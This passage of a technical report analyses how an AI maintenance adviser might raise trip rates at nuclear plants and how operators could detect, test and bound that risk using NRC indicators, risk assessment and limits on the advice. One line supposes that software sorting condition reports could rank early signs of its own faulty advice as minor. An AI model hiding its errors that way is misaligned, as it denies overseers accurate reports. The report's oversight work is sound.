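| Loss of main feedwater | All | 8.9 | 15 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Loss of offsite power | All | 3.3 | 8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Loss of a vital direct-current supply | All | 0.1 | 2 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

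The weight for a general transient is close to the round 10⁻⁶ assumed for a plain trip in the turbine calculation. Loss of the condenser has 29 times the weight of a general transient.

The index itself is a sum over all the event types:

index = Σ weight × (current rate − baseline rate)

For rare events, the current rate blends the latest count with the baseline. If one pressurised water reactor lost a vital direct-current supply during a year, the raw rate for the group would rise from 0.0012 to 0.016 a year, but the blended rate would rise only to 0.0031. Even so, that event would move the index for these reactors by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

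An extra 0.1 turbine trips a year at every pressurised water reactor would raise the index by only 8 × 10⁻⁸. The threshold for reporting to Congress was 10⁻⁵, so these trips alone would reach it only if every such reactor had about 12 extra a year. The index also uses fixed average weights. If maintenance advice weakened the barriers, the weights would stay too low until analysts updated the plant models behind them.

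The yearly limits would work better if the NRC kept them current. The old limit of 59 general transients would be useless today because trips have become much rarer. With a baseline of 0.43 per reactor-year, a limit set in roughly the same way would be about 36. The extra turbine trips would reach it in about one year in three.

An alarm still would not identify the cause. In fiscal year 2003, two event types exceeded their limits. Losses of offsite power reached 12, but eight of those came from the grid failure of 14 August, so the events were not independent. General transients at pressurised water reactors also exceeded their limit, apparently for several reasons. The NRC cautions that the index may miss changes in smaller groups of plants, such as the first few customers of a new maintenance tool.

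### Demand counts in the process industries

Oil and chemical companies count challenges more directly. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover leaks and other releases, by severity. Tier 3 includes demands on safety systems, such as an automatic shutdown or the opening of a relief valve, even if nobody is hurt. Tier 4 covers how well a site runs its safety programme, including whether inspections are overdue.

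Tier 3 leaves out devices that only protect a machine and do not help prevent a release. A similar count for nuclear plants might omit a turbine trip but would include the reactor trip that followed, which is the one that matters here. But companies use Tier 3 mainly to manage their own sites, so it does not readily provide the fleet-wide total needed to detect a small rise.

Unlike the other schemes, the functional-safety standard for the process industries (IEC 61511) requires operators to compare the actual demand rate on each automatic safety function with the rate engineers assumed when they decided how reliable it had to be. An increase that would look trivial in an industry average could already be using up that function's safety margin.

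Small numbers again make detection difficult. Suppose the designers assumed one demand every five years, and two occur in the first two years. The chance of two or more in that time is about 6 per cent at the assumed rate, and about 12 per cent if the true rate is 50 per cent higher. Two demands are too few to show which rate is right, but they give an engineer a reason to ask what has changed upstream.

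The methods in both documents would apply to nuclear plants, though neither was written for them. The next table shows how each count would perform if turbine trips rose from 0.2 to 0.3 a year at all 94 US reactors and the barriers stayed equally reliable.

| What someone counts | Where | When the rise would show |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage accidents | Whole fleet | One extra accident in about 100,000 years |
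| Unplanned scrams against the NRC threshold of 3 | One reactor | About one year in 460, often by chance |
| Baseline Risk Index | Whole fleet | Never, at the threshold of 10⁻⁵ |
| General transients against an updated yearly limit | Pressurised water reactors | After about three years on average |
| Turbine trips, counted separately | Whole fleet | After about 18 months |
| Demands against the rate assumed in the design | One reactor | Grounds for questions within years, firm evidence after 143 years |

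### Earlier signals

Eighteen months is a long time to run every reactor on bad advice, and the delay before neglected equipment starts to fail adds to that time. Analysts can look for earlier signs of trouble, which are more common than trips but are weaker evidence that the safety barriers will be challenged more often.

#### Tasks cut or postponed

The maintenance schedule gives the earliest signal. Plant staff know they have cut a task on the day they accept the recommendation, perhaps years before anything fails. The total number of cut tasks would mean little, though, because some of those tasks were useless and others introduced faults.

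The total is more informative if it covers only equipment that can trip the plant. NEI's *Critical Component Reduction*, an industry bulletin, provides a definition that can be used to select this equipment. It classes a component as critical if its failure can trip the reactor, reduce power by more than 20 per cent, or disable certain safety functions. But this test considers one failure at a time, so it could miss equipment like the Salem circulating water pumps, which can trip a plant when several are out together.

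#### Equipment condition

The condition of equipment at inspection can reveal a problem before the equipment fails. Suppose technicians used to find 10 per cent of relays out of calibration, and longer intervals between checks have raised this to 20 per cent. About 70 checks would usually be enough to detect the change, by a calculation like the one for trips. A plant might do that many during a single refuelling shutdown.

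Analysts have to divide the number of bad relays by the number of checks, because fewer checks find fewer faults. They also have to find out which defects matter, since a relay can be slightly out of calibration for years without tripping anything.

#### Minor faults and power reductions

Operators often reduce power to deal with a fault before it causes a trip. The NRC counts unplanned changes of more than 20 per cent of full power that begin within 72 hours of the discovery of a problem. It describes this count as a leading indicator and sets a threshold of 6 per 7,000 hours. When NRC staff tested the original set of indicators, unplanned power changes and failures of safety functions most closely matched their earlier judgements of plants.

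If each reactor had one such power reduction a year and bad advice raised that to 1.5, fleet-wide data could show the increase in less than four months. This would be a useful early warning only if trips tended to rise as well. An adviser that helped operators spot faults sooner might lead to more power reductions while preventing trips.

Some faults give no warning. The NRC's *FAQ Incorporated Prior to NEI 99-02 Revision 8*, a collection of rulings on which events count, describes a case in which operators reduced power because of a leak in the generator's cooling water and took the turbine off line. An access cover elsewhere in the steam system had not been tightened enough. When the turbine stopped, the pressure behind the cover fell and air leaked in. The condenser lost its vacuum, and the reactor had to scram. The operators could see the water leak in time to act on it, but not the loose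 cover. The NRC counted both a power change and a scram because they had different causes.

Trips reveal a rising challenge rate more slowly than any of these signals, but they measure challenges directly. Complicated trips are slower still unless the barriers have weakened, in which case they are the most useful events to study. A plant would benefit from using the early signals to decide where to look and trips to check whether those signals reflected a real rise in challenges.

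### How to trace a rise to the advice

Even a clear rise in trips would not show that the AI had caused it. Investigators would need a log of what the adviser recommended, for which equipment, and whether staff followed the advice. After each trip, they could then check whether staff had cut or postponed a task that might have prevented it. The log should also include cuts that people made without the software, so that investigators do not attribute them to the adviser.

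A fair way to test the advice is to make a randomly chosen half of the cuts that engineers have already approved and leave the tasks in the other half unchanged for several years. If the equipment in the first half ends up in worse condition, the cuts are the likely reason. Comparing equipment where engineers followed the advice with equipment where they rejected it would be misleading, because engineers presumably reject the suggestions that worry them most. The ones they follow could therefore turn out well even if the adviser's judgement was poor.

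If 10 per cent of relays are out of calibration on the old schedule and 20 per cent on the new one, checking about 160 relays in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The same comparison takes much longer with turbine trips, because chance now affects both groups. Detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 trips per reactor-year would take about 309 reactor-years with the tool and another 309 without it, or about six and a half years if half the US fleet used the tool and half did not.

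A company with several reactors could instead introduce the tool at one reactor at a time, in random order. Analysts would compare each reactor with its own past and with the reactors still waiting for the tool. This makes it easier to separate the tool's effect from anything that affects all the reactors at once, such as a hard winter or a new industry practice.

The gap between rollouts has to be long enough for slow wear to cause failures. In the forty-pump example, expected failures did not rise until the second year of the longer interval. If the company extended the tool to a second unit after a quiet first year, the comparison would end before it could show any harm. The waiting units also have to keep their old schedules rather than copy the longer intervals.

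### Ageing equipment and missing reports

Without a comparison group, the effects of other changes can be mistaken for the effect of bad advice. For example, the operators of a plant with an ageing turbine may be especially keen to use software to reduce their maintenance bill, but old equipment fails more often, so the plant's trips might have increased even without the software.

Other changes can also hide the effect or be mistaken for it. US reactor trips have fallen for decades, and if better controls prevent as many trips as bad advice adds, the total will not change. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that yearly trips rose slightly towards 2024, before most plants were offered AI tools. An analyst who compared 2026 with the lowest earlier years could therefore blame the software for a rise that may have begun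 before it arrived.

Scrams are hard to hide, but the counting rules leave out some borderline events. At Diablo Canyon, storms can drive kelp into the cooling-water intake. The NRC ruled that a controlled shutdown from below 25 per cent power to protect the intake screens does not count as a scram. The ruling is reasonable because reducing power first makes the shutdown gentler, but anyone relying on scram counts would not see how often kelp threatened the intake.

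Incentives can also distort a count. Industry representatives warned that counting manual scrams might discourage operators from shutting down a reactor by hand when they should. The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original.

Whether a power change counts is easier to dispute. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) describes an automatic power reduction at the Hatch plant in Georgia that levelled off just short of the 20 per cent threshold. Operators then held power between about 78 and 82 per cent while the reactor settled. The industry argued that these later movements should not count towards the threshold. Whether they count affects the plant's score but not the condition of the equipment that caused the reduction, so someone looking for early signs of neglect should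 record such events either way.

Detecting smaller faults depends on somebody recording them. At Buncefield, a gauge stuck 14 times, and staff did not consistently log the fault. AI could make such faults harder to detect if the same software proposes maintenance cuts and sorts the condition reports, because it might rank the first signs of its own mistakes as minor.

#### Fewer inspections from 2026

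US inspectors now have less time to find such signs themselves. The NRC voted in March 2026 to scale back its oversight programme. Together with other recent and proposed changes, this cuts baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The revised procedures were due to start on 1 July. They no longer include separate inspections of maintenance effectiveness or of the accuracy of indicator data, although inspectors cover parts of both in other inspections.

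The NRC has also changed how inspectors screen small problems. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the new guidance adds numerical thresholds early in the screening process and may affect how quickly lower-risk issues drop out. King notes that plants must still correct any violation inspectors find, and that the change affects only how the NRC documents findings of very low safety significance.

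There are good reasons for the cuts. The fleet's safety record has improved since 2000, and King reports that checks of the indicator data found very few violations. But that record comes from years with more inspection and much less AI. Researchers who later look for an increase in minor maintenance findings will also have to account for changes in what the NRC inspects and records.

### The barrier owner

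The turbine manager knows which tasks the plant has cut, and the PRA analyst knows how many trips a year the risk estimate assumes. The engineer in charge of the backup feedwater pumps may know only that they have started twice this year.

A plant could connect these people by issuing a short quarterly report for each barrier. The report would give the assumed challenge rate, the actual number of challenges, and any maintenance cuts, including those recommended by AI, on equipment that can cause challenges. The barrier's owner would need the authority to have a maintenance task restored while someone investigates.

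Two pump starts in a year are usually bad luck. But if the report also showed that the plant had stopped checking the turbine's trip relays the year before, the engineer could ask for those relays to be tested now, without waiting for a third trip.

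## How to bound the effect when the AI's accuracy is unknown

Counting challenges can eventually show that advice has done harm, but a single reactor may run for decades before a modest rise is clear. A plant deciding now whether to use a maintenance adviser can instead calculate how much harm the software could do if all its advice were bad. This worst case depends on the plant and on which tasks the software can change, so the analyst does not need to know how accurate the software is.

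### The worst-case calculation

The analyst starts by listing every task that the advice can change. The list includes tasks that engineers expect to keep, because they may change their minds after two years of good advice. It also includes tasks on other equipment if staff are likely to copy the software's intervals, as with the motors on the safety pumps.

The analyst then assumes that the plant drops every task on the list. Engineers would surely reject some of the worst suggestions, but nobody knows what share they would catch.

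Next, the analyst estimates how often each initiating event would occur without those tasks. This is the hardest step because the plant's records come from equipment that staff were maintaining. The forty pumps, for example, have about 0.08 failures a year with yearly servicing. If staff only replaced pumps that failed, the plant could eventually expect about 5.6 failures a year, some 70 times as many. To estimate this, the analyst would need wear measurements, manufacturers' data or experience with neglected pumps elsewhere, and should choose a pessimistic value where these disagree.

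Finally, the analyst multiplies the extra initiating events of each type by their conditional core damage probability (CCDP) and adds up the results.

Suppose that dropping every task on the list would raise turbine trips from 0.2 to 1.0 a year. With a CCDP of 10⁻⁶, the core damage frequency (CDF) rises by:

(1.0 − 0.2) × 10⁻⁶ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

If the advice also affects protection equipment and the CCDP triples, the rise is:

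1.0 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ − 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year

Including the other general transients at a typical pressurised water reactor brings the second figure to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

The effect also depends on the kind of trip. If one in 20 of the extra trips also disabled the condenser, an event weighted at 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the NRC's 2007 index, the first figure would roughly double, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

Maintenance can itself introduce faults, so dropping every task is not always the worst case. Bad software might cut the useful tasks, keep the harmful ones and add unnecessary work. The analyst should therefore not credit the cuts with avoiding any faults, and should count any new work the software can propose.

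### The NRC's limits for small increases

*An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets the usual US standard for judging such an increase. It applies when a plant asks the NRC to approve a change to its licensing basis, the requirements and commitments that come with its licence. Cutting turbine maintenance often needs no such approval, so the guide is only a point of comparison here.

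| Increase in CDF, per year | How the NRC treats the change |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Very small. The plant need not calculate its total CDF, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Small. The NRC considers it only if the plant can reasonably show that its total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | The NRC would not normally consider it |

The adviser that affects only the turbine falls in the first band, and the one that also affects protection equipment falls in the second. The NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries imprecise and examines a change more closely as it approaches a boundary. At 8 × 10⁻⁷ there is little room for error, since a true CCDP of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ would reach the boundary.

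A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency services can protect people nearby. The turbine adviser's effect would rise above the lowest band of these limits if more than one in eight of the extra core damage accidents led to such a release.

Keeping any increase in risk small is only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also comply with the regulations unless the plant requests an exemption, be consistent with defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

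Defence in depth is the most relevant of these to a load shift. The NRC includes minimising challenges to the plant in the first of four layers of defence, and says that a change should not significantly increase the likelihood of initiating events. A fivefold rise in turbine trips could fail this test even though it passes the numerical one. The plant's owner might reply that one trip a year was normal for US reactors until fairly recently. But the NRC does not accept risk figures alone as evidence that the layers are still in balance, so the owner would have to explain why the plant should rely more on its inner layers.

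Applying the principle on safety margins would probably not reveal a load shift. The principle concerns engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in the plant's safety analysis, and a plant can meet both while its pumps start five times as often.

As part of monitoring, the NRC expects plants to phase in a change slowly if its effects are uncertain and it involves many kinds of equipment. Monitoring complements the worst-case calculation because large rises in the trip rate are the easiest to detect. By the formula for trip counts, one reactor would need about four years to detect a rise from 0.2 to 1.0 trips a year, but 143 years to detect a rise to 0.3. The rises a single plant cannot detect are therefore those that add the least risk, provided its barriers stay as reliable as before.

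### How small changes add up

Ten changes that each add 7 × 10⁻⁷ a year would individually count as very small, but together they add 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the second band. Even that total may be too low, because the effects of extra trips and weaker barriers multiply. If one change raised turbine trips from 0.2 to 0.9 a year and another raised the CCDP to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, each would add 7 × 10⁻⁷ alone, but together they would add about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

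The NRC therefore expects plants to assess each change in light of earlier ones, preferably with a PRA that already includes them. For earlier changes not yet in the PRA, the plant has to list the calculated risk increases, the arguments and safeguards that justified them, and any monitoring results. A plant that combines several changes in one request should not use lower risk from rare upsets, such as earthquakes, to offset extra risk from common ones.

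But this tracking covers changes that plants submit to the NRC, and a plant might never submit fifty cancelled turbine inspections. The operator therefore needs to keep its own running total, measured from a fixed starting point. Analysts update a PRA's trip rates from recent experience. If each update became the new starting point, a plant could add 7 × 10⁻⁷ every few years and report a very small increase every time.

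A running total may soon matter more because a proposed rule would tie some nuclear plant changes to a limit on cumulative risk. Under 10 CFR 50.59, plants can make some changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if these cause no "more than minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let plants use probabilistic risk assessment to show this. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, gives the limits as an increase in core damage frequency (CDF) below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year and a cumulative CDF below 10⁻⁴.

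The turbine adviser's worst case of 8 × 10⁻⁷ would exceed the limit for a single change. But if the numerical limits were the only constraint, a plant with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ could make about 160 changes just under that limit before its CDF reached 10⁻⁴. Plants would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found little guidance on how to judge either, and recommended that NRC staff look closely at the first changes plants approve for themselves. A NukeWorker post, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule.

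### Testing all the low-significance equipment at once

Nuclear analysts already use a similar calculation for equipment that is about to receive less attention. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) introduced 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary rule that lets plants relax some special requirements, such as extra testing and documentation, for safety equipment that contributes little to safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), known as NEI 00-04, gives the industry's method for choosing this equipment.

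The method keeps the old division between safety-related and other equipment, and splits each group by its actual significance. A turbine component could therefore count as significant without having a safety classification. Safety-related equipment counts as low-significance only if the risk analysis and a separate check of defence in depth both support that rating and a panel of experienced plant staff agrees. The plant must assess whole systems so that it does not overlook a component's other functions.

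Analysts then check what would happen if the equipment became less reliable under the relaxed requirements. They multiply the failure rates of all the low-significance components by a set factor at the same time and recalculate the plant's risk. An early draft of NEI 00-04 used a factor of five. According to an NRC record from 2004, the agency's advisory committee considered the justification for that factor weak and asked for a stronger one.

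Raising all the rates together is much more informative than ranking components one at a time, which can miss the sum of many small contributions. In 2025, NRC staff were reviewing an industry proposal whose criteria for classing a component as low-significance included a contribution to core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ a year. Fifty components just under that limit could together contribute nearly 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

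For an AI adviser, however, the set factor may be too small. Servicing the forty pumps every four years instead of every year made failures 15 times as frequent. The test may also miss extra upsets. A PRA often takes the frequency of turbine trips directly from operating data, so raising the failure rates of turbine components would not change the trip frequency.

Failures from shared causes are harder to bound. The earlier pair of redundant components had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.0004, mostly from common-cause failures. If the analyst triples the failure rates, the PFD rises to about 0.0020 when common-cause failures rise in proportion, but only to 0.0015 when they are left unchanged. If a shared maintenance rule also doubled the alpha factor, the fraction of failures that disable both components, the true PFD would be about 0.0029.

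The Nuclear Energy Institute includes common-cause failures in its separate sensitivity studies, which helps account for identical components in one system failing together. But a probabilistic risk assessment may contain no link between motors in the turbine hall and motors on the safety pumps, even if staff grease both at intervals recommended by the same software. Raising each motor's failure rate would not reveal that link. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a plant should also ask whether a change introduces a new "coupling factor", something that could make several components fail together. An AI adviser used for both sets of motors would be a coupling factor.

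### Limits on what the advice can change

A plant whose worst case is too high may still be able to use the software. The NRC notes that a plant can design a change so that the main uncertainties no longer affect the decision, or make up for doubts about the analysis by applying the change less widely. For a maintenance adviser, that means limiting what the software, and the people who follow its advice, may change.

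#### A shared allowance of challenges

A challenge allowance limits the total load on a barrier from all sources. If a plant accepts at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year of extra CDF, it can allow 0.5 extra plain trips a year at a CCDP of 10⁻⁶, or one extra loss of the condenser every 46 years. The turbine adviser, any software for the feedwater pumps and engineers who make cuts by hand would share this allowance. If each had its own allowance of 0.5, the plant could have 1.5 extra trips a year.

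Actual trips are rare, so the plant would compare the allowance with the calculated worst case before accepting a change, and use trip counts as a later check.

When the allowance runs out, staff should stop making cuts and restore some of the old tasks. They should not automatically shut the reactor down, because a shutdown also relies on cooling systems. *Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants* (Mankamo, 1993) points out that if several of those systems have failed, shutting down may be riskier than running for another day while staff repair them.

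#### Tasks the AI may not touch

Excluding some tasks from the software's advice reduces the worst case. If a few relay and valve tests prevent most of the possible extra trips, excluding them might lower the worst case from 1.0 trips a year to 0.4, and the rise in CDF to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The exclusion also has to stop engineers from applying the software's interval for one relay to an excluded one.

Electrical equipment is a good candidate for this list. Weerakkody's *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault* describes an NRC review of powerful electrical faults that can cause explosions and fires. Inadequate maintenance caused four of the nine such events in the NRC's database of accident precursors. At two plants the NRC studied in detail, a few scenarios accounted for a large share of the risk from these faults, which suggests that a short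 list of excluded tasks could prevent much of the harm.

#### One train at a time

Plants often divide redundant equipment into parallel sets called trains, any one of which can do the job. Suppose each of two trains fails one time in 100 when needed, and bad advice raises this to five times in 100. If staff follow the advice on one train, the chance that both fail rises fivefold. If they follow it on both, the chance rises 25-fold, even without common-cause failures. Staff should therefore lengthen the interval on one train first, and inspect that train at the end of the longer interval before they change the other. The same rule would suit Salem's circulating water pumps.

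#### Changes that lapse

If every cut lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it, bad advice can do harm only for a limited time. With the forty pumps, a cut that lapsed after two years would end while expected failures were still about 0.5 a year, before they reached 2.6 in the fourth year. Renewal should require an inspection of the equipment, because one or two years without failures are weak evidence that the cut is safe.

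#### The barrier owner's consent

The other limits work only if someone enforces them, and the turbine manager, who gets the savings, has little reason to. If the plant must get consent from the engineer responsible for the backup feedwater pumps, that engineer sees the worst case before the plant cuts anything. This requirement does not limit the risk to any particular figure, and an engineer who gains nothing from the savings may refuse every request. A plant could reduce that problem by requiring consent only for changes that use more than a set share of the barrier's allowance, and by letting a senior manager overrule a refusal in writing.

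### Errors in the risk model

The worst-case calculation does not require knowing how accurate the AI is, but it does depend on the accuracy of the PRA. If the PRA leaves out an important accident sequence, the calculated worst case may be far too low.

Changes in the models alone can greatly alter the results. Weerakkody reports that when the NRC applied a newer method to arcing faults at one of the two plants, the estimated CDF from faults in bus ducts, which enclose heavy electrical conductors, rose more than 200-fold, from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. At the other plant, the estimate for all arcing faults fell from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. An error as large as the one in the bus-duct estimate would matter far more than anything in the turbine example.

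In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. In part of the cavity, only the stainless steel lining was left to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated that this had added 6 × 10⁻³ to the probability of core damage over one year. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that assumed a sound lid would not have included that risk.

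PRAs also model people and organisations poorly, and AI advice has its effects through them. The NRC acknowledges that analysts cannot explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects risk. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nuclear risk assessments assume far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience shows. Mankamo estimated that PRA methods suited only about a third of the proposed changes to rules on testing and permitted equipment downtime.

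These are good reasons not to rely on the calculated figure alone, but they do not undermine every limit on the advice. Changing one train at a time helps against an unpredicted shared fault, and an expiry date stops unnoticed harm. The NRC requires defence in depth alongside PRA for much the same reason, to allow for failures no analysis has foreseen. The figure is still useful for rejecting a proposal, because if the known sequences alone take the plant over its limit, adding the unknown ones will not bring it back under.

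### Good advice that fails the test

Worst-case limits can also keep out software that would have made the plant safer. An adviser that would cut turbine trips from 0.2 to 0.1 a year would lower the CDF by 10⁻⁷, but a plant could reject it because of its worst case. A strict version of the test might have blocked some of the selective maintenance that US plants adopted while their trip rates were falling.

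If the test fails, a smaller trial is a better response. The plant can start with tasks whose combined worst case is well within the allowance and add others as inspections show how the equipment ages. The analyst can then replace the most pessimistic assumptions with measurements. The calculation can stay simple for most software. The NRC accepts a simple bounding analysis when the result is very small compared with the limit, and expects more detail as the result approaches the limit.

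A shared allowance covers cuts from any source, which partly answers a possible objection that engineers make bad cuts too and nobody assumes all of theirs are wrong. Software still deserves extra caution because it can propose hundreds of cuts in a day and repeat them across the industry. If all 94 US reactors reached the worst case of 8 × 10⁻⁷, the fleet would average one extra core damage accident in about 13,000 years.

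### Industries without a PRA

Few industries have a model that estimates the probability that each kind of upset will lead to disaster. Industries without one can still calculate the factor by which accidents would increase in the worst case, as long as the advice does not weaken the barriers.

In an invented version of the hydrogen terminal, crews log ten leaks a year, stop six by hand, and leave four to the emergency shutdown. In the worst case, reassuring forecasts lead them never to step in, and the shutdown has to deal with all ten, 2.5 times as many as before. If nothing else can stop a leak, there would also be about 2.5 times as many accidents, whether the shutdown fails one time in 100 or one in 10,000. The terminal could allow, say, five emergency shutdowns a year and withdraw the adviser if there were more.

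This ratio does not show whether the risk is acceptable, since 2.5 times a tiny risk may still be tiny. To judge that, the terminal needs at least a pessimistic estimate of how often its shutdown fails, which it could base on test records. The NRC similarly estimated an average figure for arcing faults by multiplying the frequency of serious events by a deliberately high CCDP. Weerakkody cautions that the result was approximate and did not represent any particular plant.

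Several older methods need even fewer numbers, and Touzet and colleagues review two that would suit this problem. A bow-tie diagram puts the upset in the middle, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers along the lines between them. It can show which barriers the system would rely on more if a task were cancelled. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst looks for unsafe decisions and interactions even where every component works, so the analysis can include an engineer who acts on bad advice.

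Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they compared, including aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability. Fixed requirements are easier to adopt. Without a risk model, a software company can cap the number of changes each reviewer receives in a day, and a depot can forbid changing both a tank's gauge and its high-level switch in the same month.

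### Risk assessment that starts from the AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from the AI, rather than from the equipment that bad advice could affect, as all the previous methods do. It is for general-purpose systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace causal pathways from these to harm in society, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card and records the assumptions behind them.

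The method explicitly includes indirect harm. A pathway can run through several connected systems, and assessors analyse it in both directions. An assessor who worked backwards from core damage could well arrive at the turbine, but one who started from the software's capabilities might not, because sorting work orders and suggesting service intervals does not look dangerous. The danger depends on the condition of the turbine and the reliability of the pumps, which an assessor would have to learn from the plant.

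Broad bands would also hide most load shifts. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 turbine trips a year stays within the band from 0.1 to 1. Broad bands are sensible for new kinds of catastrophe, which have no data to support a precise figure, but reactor trips have decades of records. A plant could use its own PRA to estimate the size of the effect, and the method by Wisakanto and colleagues to look for ways the AI might start giving bad advice.

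Wisakanto and colleagues stress that an AI's behaviour can change with further training or a new release, which makes failure rates from past performance unreliable. These changes affect the worst-case calculation less, because it assumes that all the advice is bad. It remains valid after an update as long as the software can affect only the same tasks. If a new version can also issue work orders or recommend settings for the trip relays, the analyst has to draw up the list again.
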